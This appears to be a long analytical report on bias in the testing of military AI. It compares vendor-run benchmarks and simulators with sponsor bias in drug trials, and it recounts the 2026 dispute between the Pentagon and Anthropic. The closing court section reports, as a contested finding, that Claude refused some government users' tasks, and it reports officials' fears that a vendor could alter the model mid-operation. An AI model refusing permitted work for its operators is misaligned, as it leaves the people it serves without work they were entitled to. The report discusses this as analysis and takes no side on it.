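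The separation is more explicit at QinetiQ than at Applied Intuition. The government kept a special share in QinetiQ, which entitles it to require a compliance system for managing conflicts between the company's work for the ministry and its other business. The ministry can therefore intervene without proving that a particular test was biased. How well this works depends on what happens inside the company, since a range operator may learn about a competitor's weapon long before the public does.

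A physical range is also harder to bias than a simulator, because QinetiQ cannot control the weather over the Hebrides. It can still influence the choice of targets, instruments and dates, and a customer with no alternative range has little leverage. As more testing moves from ranges to software, the British arrangement will have to cover the simulator's assumptions as well as the people who run the trials.

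### Does the training work?

The F-35 simulator now trains pilots as well as testing aircraft. It is part of the formal curriculum at the Navy's TOPGUN school and an Air Force weapons squadron, according to Naval Aviation News (2024). Any mistake in how it models enemies could therefore distort the aircraft's score and teach pilots tactics that work only against the simulated enemy.

The test for a training product is transfer of training, meaning how far practice in one setting changes performance in another. Transfer can be negative if the simulator teaches a bad habit. For flying, researchers often measure it by the aircraft time saved. Suppose novices need 20 hours in the air to reach a standard, but only 14 if they first spend 10 hours in a simulator. The ratio is

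(20 − 14) / 10 = 0.6,

so each simulator hour replaces 0.6 hours of flying. That is a bargain if the simulator costs a tenth as much per hour. The calculation needs a comparison group that trained without the simulator, and a standard that somebody measures in a real aircraft.

Armed forces have often bought simulators without this evidence. In *Army and Marine Corps Training* (2013), GAO found that neither service had measures of how much simulation-based training improved performance. Both relied largely on expert judgement and reviews after exercises. They also lacked good cost figures, so they could not work out the best mix of live and simulated training. The finding is old and covers only two services, but it concerns their general practice rather than a single product.

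The research literature had the same gap. *Flight Simulator Training Effectiveness* (Hays, Jacobs and colleagues, 1992) found 247 articles and reports on the subject, but only 26 experiments with enough information to combine statistically. In those experiments, jet pilots who trained in both simulators and aircraft consistently did better than those who trained in aircraft alone. Simulators can clearly work, but a general result about flight simulators from decades ago cannot show that a particular AI tutor makes a better platoon commander.

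Buyers tend to see figures on how much a simulator is used rather than evidence that the training transfers. NAVAIR's one-page slide *Joint Simulation Environment* (2024) is headed "Delivering High-End Warfighting Proficiency" and reports 431 pilots, more than 4,300 F-35 sorties and more than 13,600 weapon engagements for the fiscal year. That is roughly ten sorties per pilot, which is a lot of practice against threats that no range can offer. The slide doesn't show how well the pilots flew at the end compared with the beginning, or with pilots who had never trained there. NAVAIR is a government body, so companies are not the only ones that report use instead of transfer.

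Hours trained measure only how much time the force put in. Trainees learn more slowly with a worse product, so it can record more hours, and a vendor paid by the hour or the seat has no incentive to reduce them. Trainee satisfaction is also a poor measure of learning. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 1997) pooled earlier studies and found almost no relation between how much trainees enjoyed a course and how much they learned. Soldiers can usefully report whether a headset made them sick or the controls were confusing, but they cannot easily tell whether the simulated enemy behaved like a real one, because most of them have never met a real one.

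An AI trainer adds a further problem if it also grades the officers it trains. If their scores for planning rise by 20% over a month, they may have become better planners, or they may have learned how to score well with the software. To find out which, the army could randomly assign half of a class to the AI trainer and half to the usual course, then have experienced officers grade both groups in a live exercise without knowing who had which training. The vendor could help design the exercise, but should not choose the graders or see the scenario beforehand. The exercise would not measure performance in war, but it would be much better evidence of how officers perform in the field than a log of hours.

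## What do drug trials show about sponsors who design the evidence?

Medical researchers have run randomised trials, like the proposed test of the AI trainer, for decades. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) estimates that industry pays for 70% of clinical trials. Most published trials name their funders, so researchers can compare company-funded trials with independent ones, which nobody could do for the weapons cases. Researchers make this comparison to look for sponsor bias, the tendency of studies paid for by a product's seller to favour that product.

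### Company-funded trials favour the company more often

In 2017, Cochrane, an international network that pools medical studies, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. The review, by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined 75 papers that each compared company-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

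Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 64 of every 100 company-funded studies would. Company-funded studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions, and their conclusions matched their results less often than those of independent studies did. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. Only four papers compared findings on harm, too few to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

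Bad research practice does not explain the gap. Company-funded trials were as careful as others in assigning patients to treatments at random, concealing the next assignment from the doctors enrolling them, and keeping track of patients until the end. They were better at hiding who was getting which treatment, known as blinding. A reviewer who checked each trial against the standard list of faults would have found the company-funded ones at least as good and missed the bias.

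The bias could enter through choices that such a list does not cover. Medical Xpress (2017) reports several that the reviewers named, including how a company frames the question, designs the trial and analyses the data. But companies also know their drugs well and may pay mainly for trials they expect to succeed, in which case their drugs would get favourable results more often even if every trial were fair. Newer figures have the same problem. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of the trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. But it covers only highly cited trials, and researchers probably cite trials of effective drugs most.

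### The same drugs under different sponsors

A better test is to compare trials of the same drugs funded by different companies. Heres, Davis and colleagues did this in 2006 for company-funded trials of newer antipsychotic drugs against each other, in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. In nine out of ten trials, the sponsor's drug came out best. Olanzapine won all five trials that its maker, Eli Lilly, funded against Janssen's risperidone. Risperidone won three of the four trials of the same pair that Janssen funded, according to Bioethics Today.

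Olanzapine and risperidone cannot each be better than the other overall, but each could be better in one respect if one relieved more symptoms and the other had milder side effects. Each company might then have reported a true result on the measure that favoured its drug. Heres and colleagues rated the claims in the trials' abstracts, so their figure combines differences in the data with differences in how the companies described the data.

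Oostrom took the idea further with 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. Wyeth, for example, funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor came out ahead in 12. With other funding, it came out ahead in one trial of three. Trials of paroxetine against a placebo show how the calculation works. When paroxetine's maker was involved, 47% of patients on the drug responded and 31% on the placebo did. In the other trials the figures were 25% and 23%. The difference associated with sponsorship is therefore

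(47 − 31) − (25 − 23) = 14 percentage points.

Across all the pairs, a maker's involvement raised its drug's measured advantage by 0.17 standard deviations, or 49% of the average advantage. The sponsored drug was also 73% more likely to be the best in its trial. Oostrom compared trials of the same drug against the same rival, with and without the maker's involvement, so companies' choice of promising drugs or weak rivals cannot explain these results, though Oostrom found that companies do favour both.

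Oostrom's result is mainly about antidepressants. The study included too few antipsychotic trials with varying sponsors to show an effect on their own, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the pattern in Heres's study.

### How a well-run trial can favour its sponsor

#### Comparator and dose

A company can compare its drug with a placebo, an old treatment or the best rival, and the old treatment is easier to beat than the best rival. The company also chooses the rival's dose. A dose that is too low makes the rival look weak, and one that is too high gives patients needless side effects. *Discontinuation of treatment of schizophrenic patients is driven by poor symptom response* describes a 28-week comparison in which doctors could prescribe 10 to 20 mg a day of olanzapine and 4 to 12 mg a day of risperidone. If patients do best near the bottom of risperidone's range, including patients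 on doses near the top will make the drug look worse than it is.

The choice of patients can affect a trial's result as much as the dose. An independent review in 1996 found that St John's wort, a herbal supplement, worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then backed a trial that concluded the herb did not work for major depression. The Pfizer-backed researchers objected that earlier trials had used too low a dose of the rival antidepressant. Critics replied that the patients in Pfizer's trial were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's strongest supporters did not recommend it for them. Oostrom, who recounts the dispute, generally found little difference between sponsored and other trials in dose, length or the patients' age, sex and severity of illness. Those choices explained about 4% of the sponsorship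 effect, but the estimate is imprecise and the true share could be close to half.

#### Outcome and stopping point

A depression trial can measure mood, sleep, side effects and the number of patients who drop out, at four weeks or at eight. Researchers are supposed to name one primary outcome in advance. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* examined 105 antidepressant trials, of which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had judged 52 negative or questionable. Companies or their researchers published 25 of those 52. In ten, the published article made the result positive by leaving out unfavourable outcomes or by swapping the primary outcome with a secondary one. Five more reported the negative result but made it sound favourable in the abstract.

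Choosing when to stop a trial can also create a false success. If a drug does nothing, one check at the usual 5% threshold will wrongly find an effect 5% of the time. A company that checks at five evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as one check passes, will find an effect about 14% of the time. Trial monitors normally correct for this by setting a stricter threshold for early checks. Even then, a trial that stops when the results happen to look unusually good tends to exaggerate the benefit.

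#### Publication

Some drug trials never appear in a journal, where doctors could read them. Companies seeking US approval for a drug must tell the FDA about its trials in advance, so the agency's files include those that went badly. For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and looked for the matching journal articles. These counts come from *Reporting bias in medical research*.

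| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published article would have seen positive results in 48 of 51 trials (94%), while the FDA's data showed positive results in 38 of 74 (51%). The articles also made the drugs look 32% more effective than the FDA's data did.

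Turner and colleagues compared two versions of the same trials, so their counts do not show whether companies withhold bad results more often than universities do. Journals might also have rejected the negative trials. Oostrom's data help with both problems. Trials of a sponsored drug were much more likely to be published if the drug had done well, and this link was weaker for drugs whose makers were not involved. If journals' preference for positive results were the whole explanation, the link should have been more similar in the two groups.

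Oostrom then estimated that publishing the missing trials would shrink the sponsorship effect by about 50% under one assumption about how many were missing and by about 90% under another. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that most of the bias in the evidence on these drugs came from companies leaving finished trials unpublished. They also help explain why Cochrane's reviewers found so little wrong with the sponsored studies, since a checklist applied to published trials cannot detect unpublished ones.

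### Eli Lilly and the sepsis guidelines

Clinical guidelines tell doctors how to treat a condition, much as doctrine tells soldiers how to fight. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign published guidelines in 2004 for sepsis, a reaction to infection that can destroy a patient's organs. Eli Lilly had paid for most of the work, and the guidelines recommended its drug Xigris.

The evidence for Xigris came mainly from one trial, which Lilly's monitors had stopped early. Among its 1,690 patients, the death rate was 6.1 percentage points lower on the drug than on a placebo. Partway through the trial, the researchers had changed the protocol and the cells used to make the drug, according to *Drotrecogin alfa (activated)*, a study of the drug's use in Britain. The FDA's advisers split 10 to 10. In 2001 the agency approved Xigris only for patients at high risk of death, and asked for more trials.

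#### The critics' account

Three doctors at the US National Institutes of Health made a case against Lilly in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in October 2006, and two of them restated it in *Medical Guidelines and Performance Measures* (Eichacker and Natanson, 2008). They wrote that Lilly hired the public relations firm Belsito and Company to increase sales after a disappointing start. The plan included a campaign to raise awareness of sepsis and build support for treatment guidelines. Lilly supplied more than 90% of the money for the campaign's first two phases, and many participants had financial or other ties to the company.

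The guidelines gave Xigris a B for evidence quality, while antibiotics and fluids got a D or an E, according to extracts from the 2006 article in *The Latest Stealth Marketing Story* (2006). The scale gave higher grades to evidence from randomised trials. Doctors cannot ethically withhold antibiotics from half the sepsis patients in a trial, so the standard treatment could never score well. Even an honest committee using that scale could have put Xigris, a new drug costing about $8,000 per patient, above the treatment everyone agreed was essential. The critics do not show that Lilly chose the scale.

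Their evidence about omissions is harder to dismiss. A supplement to the guidelines omitted a newer trial, which monitors had stopped because Xigris was unlikely to show a benefit. That trial enrolled less severely ill adults, for whom the FDA had not approved the drug, so the supplement's authors might have thought it irrelevant. But the sicker patients in the trial did not appear to benefit either, and it confirmed the risk of serious bleeding.

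The campaign's next phase, also funded by Lilly, turned selected recommendations into "bundles", checklists that others could use to judge a hospital's performance. One bundle included Xigris. Robert Danner, the third critic, told KPBS (2006) that if insurers started paying doctors according to whether they followed guidelines, drug companies would have even more reason to influence the guidelines.

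#### The reply

Eli Lilly's *In Response To A Letter To The Editor* (2006) said that the company had disclosed its grants, that the campaign had worked independently, and that the company did not believe it had played any part in the guidelines' content. A Lilly spokeswoman told KPBS it was a coincidence that the campaign and a Lilly-funded ethics task force had used the same public relations firm. Mitchell Levy, one of the campaign's leaders, saw nothing wrong with company money as long as everyone was open about it, but said that ideally there would be enough public money to do without it.

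At least 11 medical groups endorsed the guidelines, but the Infectious Diseases Society of America refused. Naomi O'Grady, who chaired its review panel, said she believed the guideline "was designed to promote a product". The lead critic, Peter Eichacker, had voted against approving Xigris when he was an FDA adviser, according to the Sun Journal. That gave him no financial stake, but he had formed his view of the drug before the guidelines existed.

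The campaign's leaders later wrote that safeguards had kept the funding apart from decisions on recommendations (Dellinger, Rhodes and colleagues, 2023, in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*). The campaign nevertheless stopped taking industry money and produced its 2008 edition without it. That edition downgraded Xigris. *Eli Lilly and the Surviving Sepsis Guidelines* (2008), a doctor's blog post, presented the downgrade as proof that the critics had been wrong. The proof is weak because the funding had changed by then and more evidence against the drug had arrived, so the downgrade cannot show what a Lilly-funded committee would have done.

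#### The trial that ended Xigris

In 2007 European regulators concluded that later studies had not reproduced the original result, and asked Lilly for a new placebo-controlled trial, which Lilly paid for. *Drotrecogin Alfa (Activated) in Adults with Septic Shock* (Ranieri, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) reports on the trial, which enrolled 1,697 patients at 208 hospitals and other sites. Neither the doctors nor Lilly knew who was getting the drug, and researchers at Duke University analysed the results for publication.

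After 28 days, 26.4% of patients on Xigris had died, compared with 24.2% on the placebo. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but the confidence interval allowed for at most an 8% relative reduction in deaths, far below the 19% in the original trial. Lilly withdrew the drug worldwide on 25 October 2011, before the full results were published. Until then it was on sale in 23 EU countries, the United States and Canada, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Xigris (drotrecogin alfa (activated)) to be withdrawn due to lack of efficacy* (2011).

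The seller therefore paid for the evidence that ended sales of its own product. It had less freedom to shape this trial because a regulator had asked for it, the researchers had published the protocol, and the main outcome measured was death.

The harm from the 2004 guidelines is less clear than the conflict of interest. Hospitals that followed them paid for Xigris, a drug with no demonstrated survival benefit. But serious bleeding in the final trial was about as rare on Xigris as on the placebo, and nobody has counted how many prescriptions the guidelines caused. Lilly had hoped for sales of at least $1 billion a year, but after five years they were only $200 million. The critics accepted that many contributors sincerely believed the campaign would save lives. Lilly paid for the guidelines but outside doctors wrote them, so it had less direct control than the contractor whose employee drafted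 the US Army's manual on contractors.

### Where the comparison with military AI holds

Military AI vendors make several of the same choices as drug sponsors. EdgeRunner's closed-book test against GPT-5, which favoured EdgeRunner's own model, resembles giving a rival drug the wrong dose. TRW chose which signals to score, much as a company might choose where to end a trial after seeing the results. A vendor can also run its model on ten benchmarks and publish only the best three. Buyers would then see a favourable selection of the results, as doctors reading about antidepressants did in 2004.

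Cochrane's finding on research quality suggests that carefully conducted drug studies often still produce biased results. A vendor's clean code and correct arithmetic are likewise weak evidence that it chose the right test. TRW's reviewers, for example, confirmed its calculations but accepted its selection of signals.

Oostrom's 49% figure does not apply to military AI, because it describes psychiatric drugs, whose benefits are modest and whose results depend on a clinician's rating of a patient. A detector either finds a vehicle or does not, so scoring it requires less judgement, but the choice of weather for the test can still determine whether it passes.

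### Differences that make bias likelier in military AI

Drug regulators do not buy the drugs they assess, and they can stop a company from selling them. The Pentagon buys military AI and also decides how to test it. Its testing office, DOT&E, can reject a test plan but cannot veto the weapon, and most middle-tier purchases do not need its approval for their test plans. Nobody outside the Pentagon has the power to ask for another trial, as European regulators did in 2007. Having a regulator does not guarantee good evidence, since the FDA approved the drug Xigris based on one disputed trial.

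Secrecy makes bias harder to find in military AI than in drug trials. Turner's study was possible because researchers could compare the FDA's reviews with the journal articles, but an outsider cannot compare a vendor's published benchmark with the Pentagon's classified results. Rivals are also less able to test each other's products. Psychiatric Times' *Olanzapine Versus Risperidone Rematch* recounts how Janssen criticised the method of Lilly's olanzapine trial a day after Lilly presented it, then ran its own trial. A drug company can do this because it can buy a competitor's pills, whereas a defence firm usually cannot get a competitor's targeting software.

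Military tests also produce fewer results, and those results are harder to count. The final Xigris trial recorded 425 deaths within 28 days, an outcome nobody disputed how to define, whereas Patriot's scorers could not settle what counted as an interception. Researchers compared Effexor with Prozac at least 17 times, while a weapon may get only one full operational test. A result that depends on favourably chosen conditions is less likely to stand out when there are so few others to compare it with.

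Military AI also differs from drugs in that it faces an enemy who adapts. Effexor was the same molecule throughout its 17 trials, and depression did not adapt to it. An opponent who learns how a detector works will try new camouflage, and the developer will retrain the model in response. If the detector then does worse in the field than in its test, the developer can blame the enemy's new tactics and may well be right. The enemy's adaptation does not bias the original test, but it makes any bias in that test harder to recognise afterwards.

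### Differences that make it less likely

Having one main buyer can also make bad results harder to hide. A drug company can hide bad trials because the thousands of doctors it has to persuade rely largely on journals, and none of them can demand the unpublished results. The Pentagon can make access to every test result a condition of the contract. That only helps if it wants to see the bad results, and the programme offices behind the Sergeant York and the Bradley show that it may not. Sepsis doctors could listen to several professional societies, one of which refused to endorse the guidelines, whereas a vendor whose product satisfies the Pentagon may not face a second opinion of that kind.

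Software tests are also much cheaper and faster to repeat than drug trials. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, according to Oostrom, and the last Xigris trial needed more than three years to recruit its patients. A government team with access to two vendors' detectors could run both on the same held-out images in a day and repeat the test as often as it liked. Field trials of military AI are still expensive, so this advantage is greatest for benchmarks, where vendors have the most freedom to choose the test.

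No doctor could have told from experience that Xigris did not work, because about three-quarters of the patients in the final trial were alive after 28 days with or without it. Users of military AI can sometimes see failures for themselves, as the special operators who disconnected Maven's early software did. False alarms are easy to notice, but missed targets are harder because an operator gets no alert about a vehicle that the software has overlooked.

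## Is the firms' role expertise or capture?

Contractors usually cite their expertise to justify helping to write evaluation norms. Critics call their involvement capture, meaning that an industry steers public rules away from the public interest and towards its own. Both descriptions can fit the same person, such as an engineer who knows better than anyone why a detector fails in fog but works for the company that would lose most if it were tested in those conditions.

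### The case for involving the firms

A system's maker has usually seen more of its failures than anyone else has. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote to the Pentagon to propose limits on how it could use the company's model, Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he said the proposals came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and did not second-guess the military's operational expertise. Nira Schwartz also learned of the trouble with TRW's warhead-finding filter from the inside, as an engineer at the company.

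The government could hire such people itself, but DOT&E and the CDAO's responsible-AI office are both short of staff. If these offices shut vendors out, they might produce a standard years late or not at all, and buyers would rely on the vendors' marketing figures instead.

Officials from both parties have also argued that slow testing gets people killed in war. Kathleen Hicks, deputy defence secretary under President Biden, said in 2024 that "moving fast and breaking things is necessary to win wars", as long as nobody breaks the law or the Constitution. She was speaking at an event organised by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI weapons (Schwarz, 2025, *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling*). The Trump administration adopted the phrase "speed wins" in its January 2026 strategy and ordered monthly reports on how fast its main AI projects deploy, according to *Department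 of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, an alert to contractors from the law firm Holland & Knight.

The invented detector shows that delay can do more damage than a flawed product. Operators working alone made 200 mistakes per 1,000 vehicles. With the detector they made 125 if they relied on it only in clear weather, and 225 if they relied on it in fog too. Suppose they judge 1,000 vehicles a month and a test takes six months. If they would have used the detector well, waiting costs

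6 × (200 − 125) = 450 avoidable mistakes.

If they would have trusted it too much, fielding it untested costs

6 × (225 − 200) = 150 extra mistakes.

On these figures the army should field the detector at once, unless it thinks over-reliance is more than three times as likely as good use. That assumes somebody finds the problem after six months. If nobody looks, the extra mistakes continue for as long as the detector is in service.

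Civil aviation is the usual precedent for writing standards with industry. Aircraft makers, airlines and regulators have drafted technical standards together for decades through RTCA, an American non-profit. Its software standard, DO-178C, requires the most checks on software whose failure could bring down an aircraft, and someone other than the developer must carry out some of them. So an industry can help write a demanding standard for itself. Aircraft makers have a strong reason to do so, because a crash is public and can ruin the company that caused it.

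The precedent is also a warning. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Letting a company help write a standard is less risky than letting it judge whether its own product complies. But military AI vendors face less pressure over failures than aircraft makers do, since the public may never hear about a vehicle that a detector missed.

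### The case against

Schwarz, a political theorist, argues that the way investors finance military start-ups pushes armed forces towards speed. A venture capital fund aims for very large returns within about ten years. Roughly 6% of its deals produce 60% of the returns, so those few companies have to grow enormously to cover the losses on the rest. Start-ups raise money every 12 to 18 months and should have a higher valuation each time. A start-up that waited 27 months for a verdict, as the F-35 programme did for its simulator, would go through one or two funding rounds without that verdict to show investors.

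According to Schwarz, investors try to make military buying fit their timetable through lobbying, legislation and stories about future war. Investors have a clear incentive to do this, and venture investment in American military start-ups more than doubled between 2019 and 2022. But competition with China gave the Pentagon its own reason to hurry, so the growth in investment cannot show who persuaded whom. Venture funding also does not dictate how a company behaves. Anthropic has raised billions of dollars from investors, and it later gave up Pentagon business rather than accept a contract term.

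Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, describes how norms can change without any lobbying. In her account, norms on the use of force arise partly from how engineers design weapons and how crews train with and operate them. Over several decades, air-defence systems took over more of the work of finding and tracking targets, and the operator's role often shrank to approving what the machine proposed. By the time governments began debating autonomous weapons at the United Nations, that smaller role already seemed normal.

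Benchmarks could become norms in the same way. If a programme office uses a vendor's test because nothing else is available, and the next office copies it, the test becomes the standard without any official deciding that it should. Users can also correct a norm by refusing a product that passed its test but fails in the field.

A third objection concerns who decides how much risk is acceptable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on nuclear power. Starr thought that technical experts in a democracy should measure a risk and leave society to decide how much of it to tolerate. Khlaaf and West argue that governments have not made that decision for AI, so the companies that build it have made it instead.

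Safety engineers express such decisions as numbers. In one common scheme, a safety function may fail in 1% to 10% of the cases where it is needed at the lowest level, and in no more than 0.01% at the highest. If the hypothetical detector were meant to spot civilians, its 5% failure rate in clear weather would qualify for the lowest level, but its 40% failure rate in fog would not qualify for any. Khlaaf and West contrast this with AI companies' safety frameworks, which contain claims such as a model "not causing large-scale catastrophe" without giving a figure or defining catastrophe.

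Khlaaf and West also object to general benchmarks. Aviation regulators certify a particular design against requirements for that kind of aircraft. On this view, a language model's score on puzzles or general knowledge is no evidence that it can help select targets. They also reject average human performance as a safety threshold, because AI fails differently and less predictably than people. That would rule out the Army's hoped-for comparison between a model and an average captain as a safety standard, though the comparison could still be a useful measure of skill.

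Both researchers work at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the technology industry. They make a good case that AI companies' methods are looser than safety engineers'. It is harder to show that the companies loosened military standards, because generative AI often had no earlier threshold to loosen. Armed forces also accept risks in war that a civil regulator would refuse. For example, a failure limit of 0.01% would rule out a detector that made half as many mistakes as the soldiers it assisted.

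Starr's division of labour would preserve much of the firms' contribution. A firm could report that its detector misses 40% of targets in fog, and the army could decide whether that was too many. But this wouldn't settle disputes over how much fog to include in the test, because that choice involves both technical knowledge and a judgement about which failures matter.

### What would prove capture

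Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), thought scholars alleged capture too readily, often with no evidence except that a rule suited an industry. Under the stricter standard they proposed, the accuser must give a defensible account of the public interest, show that the policy departs from it in the industry's favour, and show that the industry intended this and acted in a way that plausibly caused it.

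Two cases show how far the evidence on military norms falls short of that standard: the US Army manual that a contractor drafted, and the language-model tests that the Pentagon hired Scale AI to write.

| Element | Army manual on contractors | Scale AI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Account of the public interest | Documented: an assistant secretary of the Army had reserved tactical intelligence for the government | Easy to defend: tests should not favour the tester's own products or customers |
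| Departure from it | Partly documented: the manual left out the rule, but the Army said the ban still applied | Missing: the questions and scores are not public |
| Industry action | Documented: a contractor's employee was the main author | Documented: the company agreed to build the tests |
| Industry intent, and proof that it caused the departure | Missing | Missing |

The manual comes closer to showing capture, but the evidence still lacks a message showing that the contractor received the instruction and left it out to protect its business. For Scale AI, somebody would first have to find a bias in its tests, perhaps by comparing its questions with a set that military staff wrote alone. A similar first step is missing for the European white paper, because nobody has identified a stricter draft that its company authors weakened.

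Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Capture is weak if an industry has bent the rules but the public is still better off with them than without them, and strong if the public would be better off abolishing or replacing them. A benchmark that slightly favoured its author's customers would probably be weak capture at most, since the alternative in 2024 was often no military benchmark.

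The standard of proof for capture is hard to meet, and military secrecy makes it harder. Civilian regulators often publish draft rules and the comments on them, so researchers can see who asked for which change, but drafts of military guidance and files on military contracts usually stay private. A lack of proof is therefore weaker evidence against capture here than it would be for a rule on food labels.

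Requiring intent also excludes some of what worries the critics. In the same book, the law professor James Kwak describes "cultural capture", in which officials adopt the industry's view of the world because they share its background or admire its people. Hicks's use of a Silicon Valley motto would be an example if she had adopted the industry's outlook along with its phrase. But she might equally have reached the same view by studying China's armed forces, and documents are unlikely to show which happened.

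### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Firms sometimes want stricter rules, although accusations of capture usually assume they want looser ones. In the 1990s Raytheon was confident in its missile interceptor and asked to keep the harder test. In 2026 Anthropic insisted on restrictions that its customer wanted to remove.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

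Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, it argued instead that AI allows uses that existing law was not written to address.

The Pentagon held that the law sets the limits on military operations and that a supplier should not add its own. At a meeting on 24 February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said he could choose from many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a war. He later said the company had told him that the Pentagon would have to call it in real time for an exception to one of its limits.

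The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, makes a version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. It argues that a vendor's power to withhold important technology or set conditions on its use is an operational risk, even if the vendor, in this case Anthropic, has no intention of sabotage. A commander in the middle of a battle cannot wait for a company's lawyers to interpret a contract.

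On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and said no military contractor could do any business with it. In May the Pentagon agreed with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

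#### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another vendor, but ruled that it could not impose such broad penalties.

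On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the exclusion of Claude under a separate law, by two votes to one. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the president and the defence secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

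The difference comes partly from the statutes. The law Lin considered covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, while the one the appeal court considered covers "any person" who may manipulate how a product works. But the judges also interpreted the same events differently. The D.C. Circuit held against Anthropic the fact that Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users. Lin considered one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

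An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an overseas military operation, and the appeal court thought this had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. But Lin noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted, that Anthropic had no objection.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeal court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to do so. The exclusion stands unless the full court reverses the ruling that upheld it.

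#### Limits on use and standards of evaluation

A limit on use forbids a purpose no matter how well the system performs, whereas an evaluation norm determines whether it performs well enough. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance was a limit on use, since a more accurate model would only make the surveillance more effective. Its ban on autonomous warfare rested partly on a claim about performance, that Claude was too unreliable. The Pentagon could have tested that claim using held-out scenarios and its own pass mark.

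Before each new Claude model went into operational use, the Pentagon and the companies that host the model evaluated it, partly by comparing its answers with those of people. According to Lin's order, Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these evaluations and only responded to feedback. The dispute therefore shows that a firm may want stricter limits on use. It is not evidence that firms want harder tests, because a company could insist on both of Anthropic's limits and still prefer an easy benchmark.

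The judges' worry about unpredictable models is relevant to evaluation. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called such models "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. If opacity is the problem, it applies equally to the models that replaced Claude, and excluding one vendor does not reduce the need to test the others.

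#### The buyer's power

Eight other companies accepted the Pentagon's terms, so it could replace Anthropic. It also wrote those terms into its standards for buying AI. The January strategy gave the CDAO 90 days to create benchmarks for models' "objectivity" and make them a primary buying criterion, and 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Holland & Knight warned contractors that the choice of vendor might come to depend partly on their willingness to support such use. Here the buyer was pushing to remove a restriction, whereas in the usual account of capture the industry does so.

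The Pentagon's power over Anthropic was limited because it still wanted the company's product. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" and attached new contract language. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. That risk could also harm evaluation, because a vendor that knows its model is not ready for a weapon may hesitate to tell the customer. Nobody has shown that any vendor has kept quiet for this reason.

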